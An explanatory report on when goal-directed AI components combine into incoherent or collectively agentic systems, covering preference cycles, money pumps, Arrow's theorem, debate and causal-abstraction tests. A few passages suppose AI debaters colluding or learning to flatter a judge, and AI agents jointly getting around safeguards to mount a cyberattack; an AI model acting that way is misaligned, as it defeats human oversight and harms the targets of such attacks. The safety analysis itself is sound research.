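# When goal-directed AI components combine into a less coherent system

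## Components, composites and coherence

Engineers build many AI systems out of several parts that each pursue a definite goal, such as models that vote on an answer, agents that trade with one another, reviewers that can each block a proposal, or debaters that argue opposite sides. Even if each part behaves coherently, the whole system's choices can depend on the order in which options come up, or fit no goal at all. Economists and philosophers found the same problem in electorates, markets and committees, and most of the theory comes from their work.

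A panel of three AI reviewers, for example, might have to choose among plans A, B and C. Each reviewer has a fixed ranking of the plans. The panel votes by majority on one pair, then on the winner against the remaining plan. For certain sets of rankings, whichever plan is left out of the first vote wins, even though no reviewer changes its ranking. C wins if the panel starts with A against B, A wins if it starts with B against C, and B wins if it starts with A against C. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785.

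Each reviewer is a *component*, a part of a system that can be described on its own as choosing actions to reach a goal. The two-stage vote is the *aggregation rule*, the procedure that turns the components' choices, rankings, bids or arguments into an output. The components and the rule together make up the *composite*, which here is the panel.

Aggregation rules differ widely. Voting counts the components' choices or rankings and selects the option with the most support. In a market, components trade at prices that adjust until supply meets demand, and the output is a set of prices and holdings. A veto lets any component block a change, so the composite changes only when every component allows it. In an opposed pair, two components compete, often in a *zero-sum game*, where one side's gain equals the other's loss, and the output comes from their contest.

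### Goals, rankings and utility

A system is *goal-directed* if assuming that it pursues one goal predicts its behaviour well, including under changed conditions. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a measure of it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The score records how much better one predicts the mouse's moves by assuming that it is pursuing the cheese than by guessing at random. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that heads for it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always turns left also scores zero, even though it reaches the cheese half the time, because its moves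 don't depend on where the cheese is.

Any behaviour fits some goal, however, if the goal is empty enough. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. One could credit it with the goal of doing so. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point to the limiting case of a goal that rates all outcomes equally, which is consistent with any behaviour because it yields no definite prediction. They exclude as trivial any agent whose behaviour stays the same whatever the rest of the system does. The claim that no goal predicts a composite's behaviour is interesting only if empty goals are excluded.

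A system's preferences can be described by how it ranks outcomes. They are *complete* if, for any two outcomes, the system prefers one or counts them as equally good. They are *transitive* if a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) call preferences with both properties coherent, because every outcome can then be given a number such that x gets a higher number than y exactly when the system prefers x. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same ranking as 100, 5, 1.

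Choices under risk need two further axioms, independence and continuity, which Gustafsson (2022) lists in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Independence means that mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options does not reverse the preference between them. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. Given all four axioms, the numbers become a *utility function*, meaning that the system always chooses the available option with the highest expected number. An even chance of 10 or 0, for example, counts as 5.

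A system is *coherent* if its choices fit one ranking of outcomes that is stable over time. Composites can fail this standard in four ways: their preferences form a cycle, their ranking leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, their ranking reverses over time without explanation, or no single goal predicts what they do.

### Four ways to fall short

The panel of reviewers has a *preference cycle*. Its majorities favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, so each plan loses to another. The standard argument against cycles is the *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the system, that leaves it worse off by its own ranking. In Gustafsson's example, set in a dean's office in 1955, you hold contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. You prefer contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A for the pay. You prefer contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C for the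 prestige, and you also prefer A to B for the prestige. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps you hold contract A again and are $60 poorer.

Someone who foresaw the whole sequence would stop after the first swap, and critics have often dismissed the argument on that ground. Gustafsson replied with a money pump that works on people with foresight. The dean announces all his offers in advance. You can pay a fee now and keep A. If you refuse, he will offer you B for nothing. If you refuse that, he will offer you C for nothing, and if you refuse everything, you keep A for nothing. Reasoning backwards, you would accept the last offer, since you prefer C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave you with C, so you would take B, which you prefer. Refusing the opening offer would then leave you with B, so if the fee is small, you pay it to keep a contract you already had.

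Preferences can also have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, who finds neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other. Adding a seventh day at the beach doesn't change this. If she considered the two options equally good, the extra day would make her prefer the beach, so her preferences are *incomplete* rather than indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) observes that some gaps close with more information or reflection, while others never do.

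Theorists disagree about whether a gap in preferences is a fault. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists do not regard completeness as a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson does, but grants that the simplest money pump against gaps permits a loss without forcing it. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a committee that needs unanimity and, when it has no preference between two options, keeps whichever it already has. Nobody can drain money from this committee, but its final choice depends on the order in which it met the options, a property called *path dependence*. Some systems that are incoherent in the strict sense therefore waste nothing.

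Preferences can reverse over time even if they have no cycle or gap at any single moment. For example, a worker who plans to save for retirement ranks saving above spending for every future month. But when each month arrives, the worker prefers to spend on one more small indulgence, though nothing has changed except that the date is closer. The definition covers only *unexplained* reversals, because a change of mind that follows new information is not a failure of this kind.

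Behaviour can also fail to fit any goal except the empty one without showing any of these defects. A comment on Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, an essay about agents composed of other agents, uses the game of matching pennies as an example. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Against a rival who would exploit any pattern, the best policy is to toss the coin, so each player's tossing makes sense as an attempt to win. Treated as a single agent that controls both coins, however, the pair produces each of the four possible results equally often. An agent that preferred some results to others would avoid the worse ones, so the pair's behaviour fits only the empty goal, under which all four are equally good.

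### Error, noise and bad goals

Incoherence is different from error, though people often call a system incoherent when they mean that it gets things wrong. If all three reviewers rank an insecure plan first, the panel picks it under every voting order, so the verdict is coherent but mistaken. The cycling panel is incoherent, but it may do no damage if all three plans are sound.

Noise is easier to confuse with incoherence, partly because of vocabulary. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of AI models into bias, the tendency to settle on one particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter of answers across repeated attempts. It defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, which ranges from 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake to 1 for a model whose errors come entirely from scatter. This measure is useful, but it does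 not capture incoherence in this report's sense. The cycling panel, for example, has no scatter when the voting order is fixed, because it returns the same plan on every run.

A system that chooses noisily can still have a consistent underlying ranking. Mazeika and colleagues model each outcome's value as a random draw around a fixed average μ with variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the system picks the outcome with the higher average about 76 per cent of the time. Enough repeated choices will therefore reveal the system's ranking, whereas repeating the panel's choices will reveal its cycle.

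Mazeika and colleagues used this model to test 23 language models on pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. This is good evidence that a single model can come close to transitivity, and so that coherent components are not just a theoretical assumption. The evidence on completeness is weaker because the models had to answer "A" or "B" and could not indicate that they had no ranking for a pair. The researchers instead used the models' decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness.

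A group with a harmful goal is the opposite of an incoherent one. Jørgensen and colleagues cite the danger that several AI agents combine abilities that are harmless on their own, get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. If such a group switches to a new route whenever a defender closes the old one, we can predict its behaviour very well from a single goal.

### Where the system ends

All of this assumes a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and moving that boundary can change the answer. Debate is an example. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed a scheme in which two AI debaters answer a question, take turns making statements, and try to convince a human judge, who picks the winner.

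A single debater, treated as a system on its own, maximises its probability of winning, and that goal explains its concessions, attacks and choice of evidence.

If we treat both debaters as a single system, that system has no goal of its own. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the first debater's expected payoff is the probability p that the verifier, which acts as the judge, accepts its case, and the second's is 1 − p. These always sum to one, so every possible debate maximises the total equally well. Weighting the payoffs unequally doesn't give the pair a goal that fits its behaviour either. If the first debater's payoff has weight w and the second's has weight 1 − w, the weighted total is (1 − w) + (2w − 1)p. For any w above one half, this total grows with p, so a pair maximising it would let the first debater win, whereas the actual debaters both try to win.

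Whether a pair of debaters brings out the truth depends on the judge. Two debaters trained to win would learn to flatter a judge who rewarded flattery. The judge is part of the pair's surroundings, so replacing the judge counts as a change of conditions, and the pair's supposed goal of bringing out the truth does not survive it.

If the judge counts as part of the system, replacing the judge produces a different system. The test is then how the system behaves as the questions vary, and on this test it may again appear to have a goal. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the purpose of debate as providing an accurate training signal on questions too hard for humans to judge directly. Neither debater pursues that purpose as such. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly rates a debate design by how little error remains when both sides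 play optimally. Whether the debaters and judge together behave as a truth-seeker depends on the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that claim is false, the goal that best predicts the verdicts may be persuasiveness rather than truth.

Abel and colleagues conclude from cases of shifting boundaries, among others, that agency always depends on a frame of reference, and they regard the choice of frame as arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept something close to that result, arguing that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits. They give the example of a mouse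 that could be after this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger, and doubt that observation can settle such questions in general. When they add a second mouse, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the usual single-agent model no longer works, and the computation needed for the game-theoretic substitutes grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a practical difficulty for composites, which contain many such mutual dependencies.

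Whether preferences form a cycle also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Gustafsson notes that splitting outcomes finely enough removes any cycle, for instance by treating "A when B was the alternative" and "A when C was the alternative" as different outcomes. He therefore separates outcomes only where a rational chooser could care about the difference.

Whether a system counts as coherent depends on which parts we include in it, which outcomes we treat as distinct and which goals we consider, and different purposes will favour different choices. Once we have made those choices, coherence is a fact about the system's behaviour, not a matter of taste. If the outcomes are the three plans, each reviewer has a ranking, but the panel's preferences form a cycle. These findings do not conflict, because they describe different systems.

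## Testing whether a group of components acts as one agent

A system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed, because we can construct a trivial utility function that fits any behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this argument, which *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. If a utility function assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches the creature produced and 0 to every other sequence, the creature maximises it perfectly.

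Any group of components, like a twitching creature, can be described as maximizing some utility function. A constant function, which values all outcomes equally, fits any group. So does a function copied from the group's past behaviour, but it can be written only after the group has acted, and it doesn't predict what the group would do if circumstances changed. A useful test has to exclude both functions.

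MacDermott and colleagues exclude goals copied from a system's own behavior by not allowing a goal to refer to the system's actions. Their mouse can have a goal about getting the cheese, but not about turning left. Without this restriction, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, and measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would be uninformative. Easy goals also score lower. In one experiment on a small grid, widening the target from one square to as many as four lowered the score for pursuing it, because more policies would have reached it anyway.

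MacDermott and colleagues' score depends on the conditions in which the behaviour took place. Two almost identical policies can score very differently if an early difference sends them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that intervening on the system might separate its true goals from goals that only happen to fit its behaviour.

### Matching a detailed model to a simple one

Jørgensen and colleagues base their test for groups on interventions. They use *causal abstraction*, a method for checking whether a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one.

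The detailed model describes the components in layers. One layer contains events, such as an action, the state that follows and the reward. Another contains the rules that produce those events, including each component's policy and the probability that an action leads to a given state. A component counts as an agent if its policy is a best response whatever the other rules are, meaning that no other policy would give it higher expected utility.

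The simple model puts a single agent in place of the group. Two translations connect the models: τ converts detailed events into simple ones, and ω converts a change in the detailed rules into a change in the simple rules. To run the test, we change a rule in the detailed model, let the components settle, and translate the result with τ. We then translate the same change with ω, apply it to the simple model, and let the single agent respond. Writing M for the detailed model with events V, M* for the simple model with events V*, and y for the change, the probabilities must match:

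P[M; y](τ(V)) = P[M*; ω(y)](V*)

This must hold for every change that ω covers, including no change, so the simple model must also fit the group's ordinary behaviour. In the strong version of the test, every possible change to the simple model must also correspond to some change in the detailed one.

To exclude the empty goal, Jørgensen and colleagues also require the agent to be *non-trivial*, meaning that it acts differently on the same observations under at least two settings of the surrounding rules. For example, a mouse that follows the smell of cheese is a non-trivial agent if it would stop following the smell once the smell led to a trap. A mouse whose policy would stay the same under every such change doesn't qualify, even if that policy has often led it to cheese.

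Proposition 16 uses this definition to rule out collective agency in some cases. A group is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, each component in the group follows a fixed rule whatever happens to the other rules, and the simple model keeps every distinction among the inputs the group receives. The proof takes any two settings of the simple model's surroundings and finds changes in the detailed model that produce them. The components' rules are the same in both cases, so the components respond to each input in the same way. The matching condition then implies that the same is true in the simple model.

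The requirement about inputs matters because a coarse description can make a component with a fixed rule look as if it adapts to its surroundings. Suppose a component answers yes to signal A and no to signal B, but the simple model records only that a signal arrived. If the surroundings switch from sending A nine times in ten to sending B that often, the component seems to change its policy from mostly yes to mostly no.

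Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could provide assurance that AI debaters are not jointly pursuing an unintended goal. Proposition 16 alone would give little assurance. A debater's weights no longer change after training, so it follows a fixed rule. The proposition therefore applies even to two debaters that learned to collude during training. If the model includes training, each debater's rule depends on the other's, and the proposition no longer applies.

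### A goal that neither part has

Combining components can also produce a goal that none of them has alone. An *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has a critic that estimates the reward for each action and an actor that picks the action with the highest estimate. *Discovering Agents* (2022) analysed a one-step version in which the actor's utility is Y, the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the reward. Neither part maximises the reward. An inflated estimate would raise the actor's utility even if the reward stayed the same, and the critic would get its maximum utility by correctly predicting a low reward.

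*Discovering Agents* concluded that the correct causal diagram of this system has two agents. It also included a coarser diagram with only one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the paper gave no argument for why the coarser diagram might be valid, and they supplied one by showing that the one-agent model passes the strong form of their test.

For example, suppose there are two actions and two states. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.9; otherwise the system ends in state 0. The probability of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. The critic's best estimates of expected reward are 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 for action 0 and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73 for action 1, so the actor picks action 1. If we swap the two states' reward probabilities, the estimates become 0.66 and 0.17, and the actor picks action 0. A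 single agent that maximised reward directly would compare the same numbers and make the same choices, for any probabilities. The pair is also non-trivial, because its action changes when the rewards do.

The pair acts as one agent when its environment changes but not when someone alters its parts, because its match with the one-agent model depends on the critic being free to update. If someone freezes the critic's estimates at 0.24 and 0.73 and then swaps the rewards, the actor keeps choosing action 1, which now yields an average reward of 0.17 when 0.66 is available. The one-agent model has no variable for the critic, so ω cannot translate this kind of tampering.

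The standard graphical test for incentives, applied to the two parts separately, suggests that neither has any incentive to control the state. The pair does have one, because the state determines the reward. A safety analysis of only the separate parts would miss this incentive.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that components that share a goal do not necessarily act as a single agent. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if both choose 1, both receive 1 if both choose 0, and they receive nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. If each instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both pick 1, and the pair passes the test.

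*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes a similar distinction between planning and learning. When all the agents in a game receive the same payoff, a central planner who chooses everyone's action faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem. Agents that learn separately do not, because several joint actions may be equally good and nothing determines which one each agent will aim for. For example, two robots meeting in a corridor can pass if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, but they collide if one picks left and the other picks right.

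### Countries as single agents

Exact matches are rare outside small examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a one-agent description fits. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore benefit from some pollution in their own country but are harmed as the world total rises.

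The interventions lowered a for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. The simulation then computed the resulting Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. In the simple model, each country is one player with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Economists call a stand-in of this kind a *representative agent*. Its equilibrium choice is

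q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B.

Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into a value of α for each country. They used 1,000 sets of interventions for training and 500 others for testing, under three voting rules. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that held without the interventions.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
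|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* rule, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them make truthful reporting each citizen's best strategy. The country picks the pollution level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. That sum has the same form as a single country's utility, so each country is exactly one agent by construction. The remaining error of 0.062 therefore comes entirely from fitting the model, so this result is more a check on the method than a finding about voting.

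Under *median voting*, each citizen has one ideal level of pollution given what other countries do, and the country adopts the middle one. In effect, one citizen's preferences set the level, although an intervention can change which citizen that is. The error is 0.142, so this shifting hardly matters here. But the setting is favourable, because majority preferences cannot cycle when options lie along a line and each voter's preferences have a single peak. Arrow's theorem concerns choices without that structure.

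A *random dictator* is a citizen drawn by lot, whose preferences alone determine the country's policy. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of learning a translation for this rule, but much of the error comes from the draw itself, which no model given only the interventions could predict. The baseline error is almost four times as large as under the other rules, because pollution levels vary with the draw even when nobody's preferences change. The citizens' values of *a* run from 0.35 to 0.65, while an intervention lowers *a* by at most 0.1, so which citizen is drawn can matter more than the intervention.

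Luck explains why both errors are large, but not why the model did worse than the baseline. The equation for q can be rearranged as α = 2(q + δQ), so any set of pollution levels can be produced by some values of α. The network could therefore have matched the baseline by giving the same five values of α every time. It probably did worse because it overfitted, as it had 1,000 inputs and only 1,000 noisy examples to learn from. Estimating δ was also a problem because luck moves a country's pollution and the world total together, which biases the usual estimate. Jørgensen and colleagues used an average over citizens instead.

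The 9.3 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that a country whose dictator is chosen by lot lacks a goal. After the draw, each country has exactly its dictator's goal, and a model given the winners could predict the countries' choices. A country's coherence over time depends on how often it holds the draw. It has one stable ranking if it draws once and keeps the winner, but if it draws again for every decision, its ranking can reverse from one decision to the next by chance.

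The same equation raises doubts about the two successes. Since some α fits any pollution levels, a flexible enough translation could make the countries look like agents under any voting rule that gives a definite result, even an erratic one. The low errors show that a network could learn the translation from 1,000 examples, which is evidence that the countries behave regularly but not quite evidence that they have goals. A stricter test would require each country's α to depend only on changes to its own citizens. The same α and δ would then have to predict how the country responds to whatever happens abroad. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule would pass exactly. It is unclear whether median voting would pass, because the network received the changes to all 1,000 citizens at once.

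Causal abstraction has this weakness in other uses as well. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions and with no limits on the translation, any algorithm can match any neural network perfectly. In its experiments, even networks with random, untrained weights matched the chosen algorithms almost perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately leave ω almost unrestricted and argue that any further limits should come from the application. That is reasonable as mathematics, but a claim of collective agency is then only as strong as the limits placed on the translation, and without such limits the triviality problem returns.

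### Whether every member gains

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) starts from the members' interests instead. It treats a group as a composite agent in the fullest sense when every member gains by merging.

They represent each component as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, such as the next word in a text. The distribution stands for what the component favours as well as what it predicts, so its utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). They chose the logarithm because language models train to maximise the log-probability of their training text. There are two standard ways to pool the distributions, with weights βᵢ that add up to one:

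Linear pool: P(o) = Σᵢ βᵢPᵢ(o)

Logarithmic pool: P(o) = (1/Z) Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

The linear pool is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. It is a random dictatorship, because it gives the same result as picking one member at random, with chances equal to the weights, and letting it decide. The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one, which amounts to averaging the members' utilities. Any member with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, since that makes the whole product zero. AI models can be combined either way, by averaging their output probabilities (linear pooling) or their logits, the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed (logarithmic pooling).

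A member's gain is its expected utility under the pool minus its expected utility when it acts alone:

Δᵢ = Σₒ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σₒ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

With only two outcomes, merging two members that disagree under the logarithmic pool can't make one better off without making the other worse off. If member i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the member's gain simplifies to (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)). A member that thinks one outcome is more likely therefore gains only if the pool gives that outcome an even higher probability than the member does. The pool can't do this for both members because its probability always falls between theirs. For example, if the members give the first outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, an equally weighted pool gives it about 0.79, so the first member gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If they start on opposite sides of one half,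 at 0.2 and 0.8, the pool gives 0.5 and both lose 0.42.

Under linear pooling, the same impossibility holds for any number of outcomes and members. The average of different distributions is more spread out than those distributions are on average. It then gives too much probability to outcomes that each member rates low, and the weighted sum of the members' gains is always negative.

With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone. Lee and colleagues construct cases in which the members share a favourite outcome but each has a different second choice. With two members, the probabilities might look like this:

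| Outcome | Member 1 | Member 2 | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared favourite | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| Member 1's second choice | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Member 2's second choice | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

Each member gives the other's second choice almost no probability, so the pooled distribution concentrates on their shared favourite outcome, and each gains about 0.13. They can gain only because a member acting alone draws its outcome at random from its own distribution, and so misses its favourite a tenth of the time. A component that always got its favourite outcome alone would gain nothing from any merger.

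Lee and colleagues prove that in some groups, at least one member loses no matter what positive weights the members receive. If a member is itself a pool of smaller components, it can gain from a merger while one of those components loses. Without the requirement that everyone gains, pooling would be a trivial test, in the same way that any behavior maximizes a constant utility function. Any distribution without zeros can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct members, so being able to split a model into "subagents" doesn't reveal anything about its internal structure.

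A group can pass one of the two criteria and fail the other. The test of Jørgensen and colleagues does not measure whether the members benefit. By that test, a country using the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule is exactly one agent, even if many of its citizens would much prefer to set the pollution level themselves. The test also applies only to components that have already settled into an equilibrium, so it does not cover cases where learning agents keep cycling through strategies in response to each other.

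The criterion of Lee and colleagues tests a composite at a single moment, without changing anything to see how it responds. The pair in the table passes, but if both members' distributions stay fixed whatever happens around them, Proposition 16 implies that the pair is at most a trivial agent. The criterion also treats a component's predictions as its goals, which is a strong assumption because a model can predict a crash without favouring one. It is also very hard to meet when there are few options. For example, if two AI reviewers can only approve or reject a plan, and they differ in how strongly they lean towards approval, they can never both gain by pooling their judgments, even if a single goal predicts every joint verdict.

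## Majority voting and preference cycles

With two options, majority voting is hard to improve on. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never makes a winning option lose because it gained a vote. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives the proof. With three options, these properties no longer guarantee that a group's choices are consistent with one another.

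In the panel from the first section, reviewer 1 ranks the plans A, B, C, reviewer 2 ranks them B, C, A, and reviewer 3 ranks them C, A, B. Reviewers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, reviewers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and reviewers 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If the panel votes between two plans and then between the winner and the third plan, the third plan always wins, because two of the three reviewers prefer it to the winner of the first vote.

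A dealer could exploit this. Suppose the panel holds plan A, each swap costs one token from a shared budget, and every reviewer cares more about the plan than about a few tokens. The dealer offers C for A, and reviewers 2 and 3 accept. He offers B for C, and reviewers 1 and 2 accept. He then offers A for B, and reviewers 1 and 3 accept. The panel holds A again but has three fewer tokens. Each swap moved two reviewers up one place in their rankings and moved the other from its first choice to its last. All three reviewers are worse off, although each voted for two of the three swaps.

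### Voters who look ahead

A panel whose reviewers knew the whole sequence of offers and one another's rankings would pay this dealer only one token, as a single person with foresight would. The reviewers would see that if the panel accepts the second offer, it will hold B, then accept the last offer and end up with A. If it refuses the second offer, it keeps C. Reviewers 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so they would vote for the first swap and against the second.

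Foresight does not protect the panel from the other money pump in the first section, in which the dean announces in advance that the panel can pay a fee to keep A or else receive free offers of B and then C. The panel's majorities form the same cycle as the preferences in that example, so the same backward reasoning applies. Reviewers 2 and 3 would take C at the last offer. To avoid that, reviewers 1 and 2 would take B at the offer before it, and to avoid B, reviewers 1 and 3 vote to pay at the start. The panel gives up a token for a plan it already had, even though all three reviewers would rather have kept A for free.

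The panel would have to vote on any advance pledge to refuse every offer, and a rival pledge to take C would beat it two votes to one. A pledge to take B would then beat the pledge to take C.

The winner under each voting order also changes if reviewers anticipate later votes. Suppose the panel starts with A against B. Reviewer 1 ranks C last and can see that A would lose to C in the next vote, so it votes for B, which then beats C.

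| First vote | Winner if reviewers vote by their rankings | Winner if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | B |
| B against C | A | C |
| A against C | B | A |

Whoever sets the order can still get any of the three plans, as long as they know which way the reviewers vote.

### Any pattern of majorities

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that larger groups can produce any pattern of majorities, even when each voter has a consistent ranking. If someone picks a winner for every pair of options, however arbitrarily, there is a group of voters whose majorities match every pick.

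The construction adds two voters for each pair of options. If X is supposed to beat Y, one voter ranks X first, Y second and the remaining options below them in any order. The other ranks those remaining options first, in the reverse order, followed by X and then Y. Both voters prefer X to Y, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Four options make six pairs, so 12 voters are enough. Adding one more voter with any ranking makes the total odd without changing any result, because each winner leads by two votes.

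Erratic choices by an ensemble of AI models are therefore no evidence that any of the models is erratic. Finding out whether a model is erratic requires testing it separately.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings, whether majority voting or any other, can meet all five of his conditions when there are two or more voters and three or more options.

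*Unrestricted domain* means the rule works for every combination of rankings. Designers need this if they can't predict how the models in an ensemble will rank new options, or if they expect to replace some of the models.

*Unanimity* means that if every model ranks plan A above plan B, so does the ensemble. Without this condition, the ensemble could choose B even when every model ranks A higher.

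*Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the most demanding of the five conditions, means that the ensemble's ranking of A and B depends only on how each model ranks A against B. The ensemble can then compare two plans without considering any others, and nobody can change the result by adding a third plan. The condition also prevents the ensemble from accounting for how strongly a model prefers A to B.

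*Non-dictatorship* means that no model's preferences always prevail. An ensemble with a dictator is little more than a single model, since the other models affect the result only where the dictator has no preference.

*Transitivity* means that the ensemble's ranking never contains a cycle. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) build completeness into their definition of a rule, so transitivity is the only other requirement for coherence. Their version of the theorem states that any rule that meets the first four conditions must produce a cycle for at least one set of rankings.

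The proof in Grossi's notes relies on *decisive* groups. A group is decisive for X over Y if the ensemble ranks X above Y whenever all the group's members do. A group that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for X over Y, its members rank four options in the order W, X, Y, Z, and all the other models rank W above X and Y above Z. The ensemble then ranks W above X and Y above Z by unanimity, and X above Y because the group is decisive for that pair, so it ranks W above Z by transitivity. The other models could rank W and Z either way, so by independence the group is also decisive for W over Z.

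Similar reasoning shows that if we divide an ensemble into two groups, exactly one of them is decisive. With three reviewers, the proof then has two cases. If one reviewer is decisive alone, it is a dictator. If none is, every pair is decisive, which amounts to majority voting, and Condorcet's rankings produce a cycle.

For larger ensembles, the proof also requires that the members shared by any two decisive groups form a decisive group. Otherwise one could assign rankings, similar to Condorcet's, that force a cycle. Suppose that no single model is decisive. Then every group that leaves out just one model is decisive, and so is the group of members they all share. But that group is empty, and an empty group can't be decisive, because the whole ensemble is. So one model must be a dictator.

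A cycle among three options doesn't have to affect the rest of a ranking. Three plans might beat one another in a cycle while a fourth beats them all. Livson and Prokopenko strengthen Arrow's theorem by proving that, under the same four conditions, some set of individual rankings produces a cycle that runs through every option, so that no option is first, second or last.

An ensemble can have a preference cycle and still behave almost coherently. In the main case of the proof, the ensemble's output matches an ordinary ranking except that the last option beats the first. With ten options, 44 of the 45 pairwise results fit a single ranking, though the one exception means that every option loses to at least one other.

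### How often majorities cycle

Arrow's theorem guarantees that a troublesome set of rankings exists, but not that it will come up often. The usual first estimate of how often assumes that voters pick their rankings at random. Three plans have six possible rankings, so three reviewers have 6³ = 216 combinations. A cycle appears only if each reviewer holds a different one of Condorcet's three rankings, or a different one of those rankings reversed. This happens in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 1 in 18.

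Adding voters raises the chance of a cycle a little. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated in 1952 that this chance approaches 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 8.8 per cent, as the number of voters grows.

Adding options has a much larger effect. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that with n options and three or more random voters, the chance of at least one cycle is no lower than

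1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast. They proved a bound of the same form for voters who lean towards some options. In this version, each option has a weight, and each voter fills in a ranking from the top, picking every next option with a probability proportional to its weight. The constants then depend on the number of voters and on how unequal the weights are.

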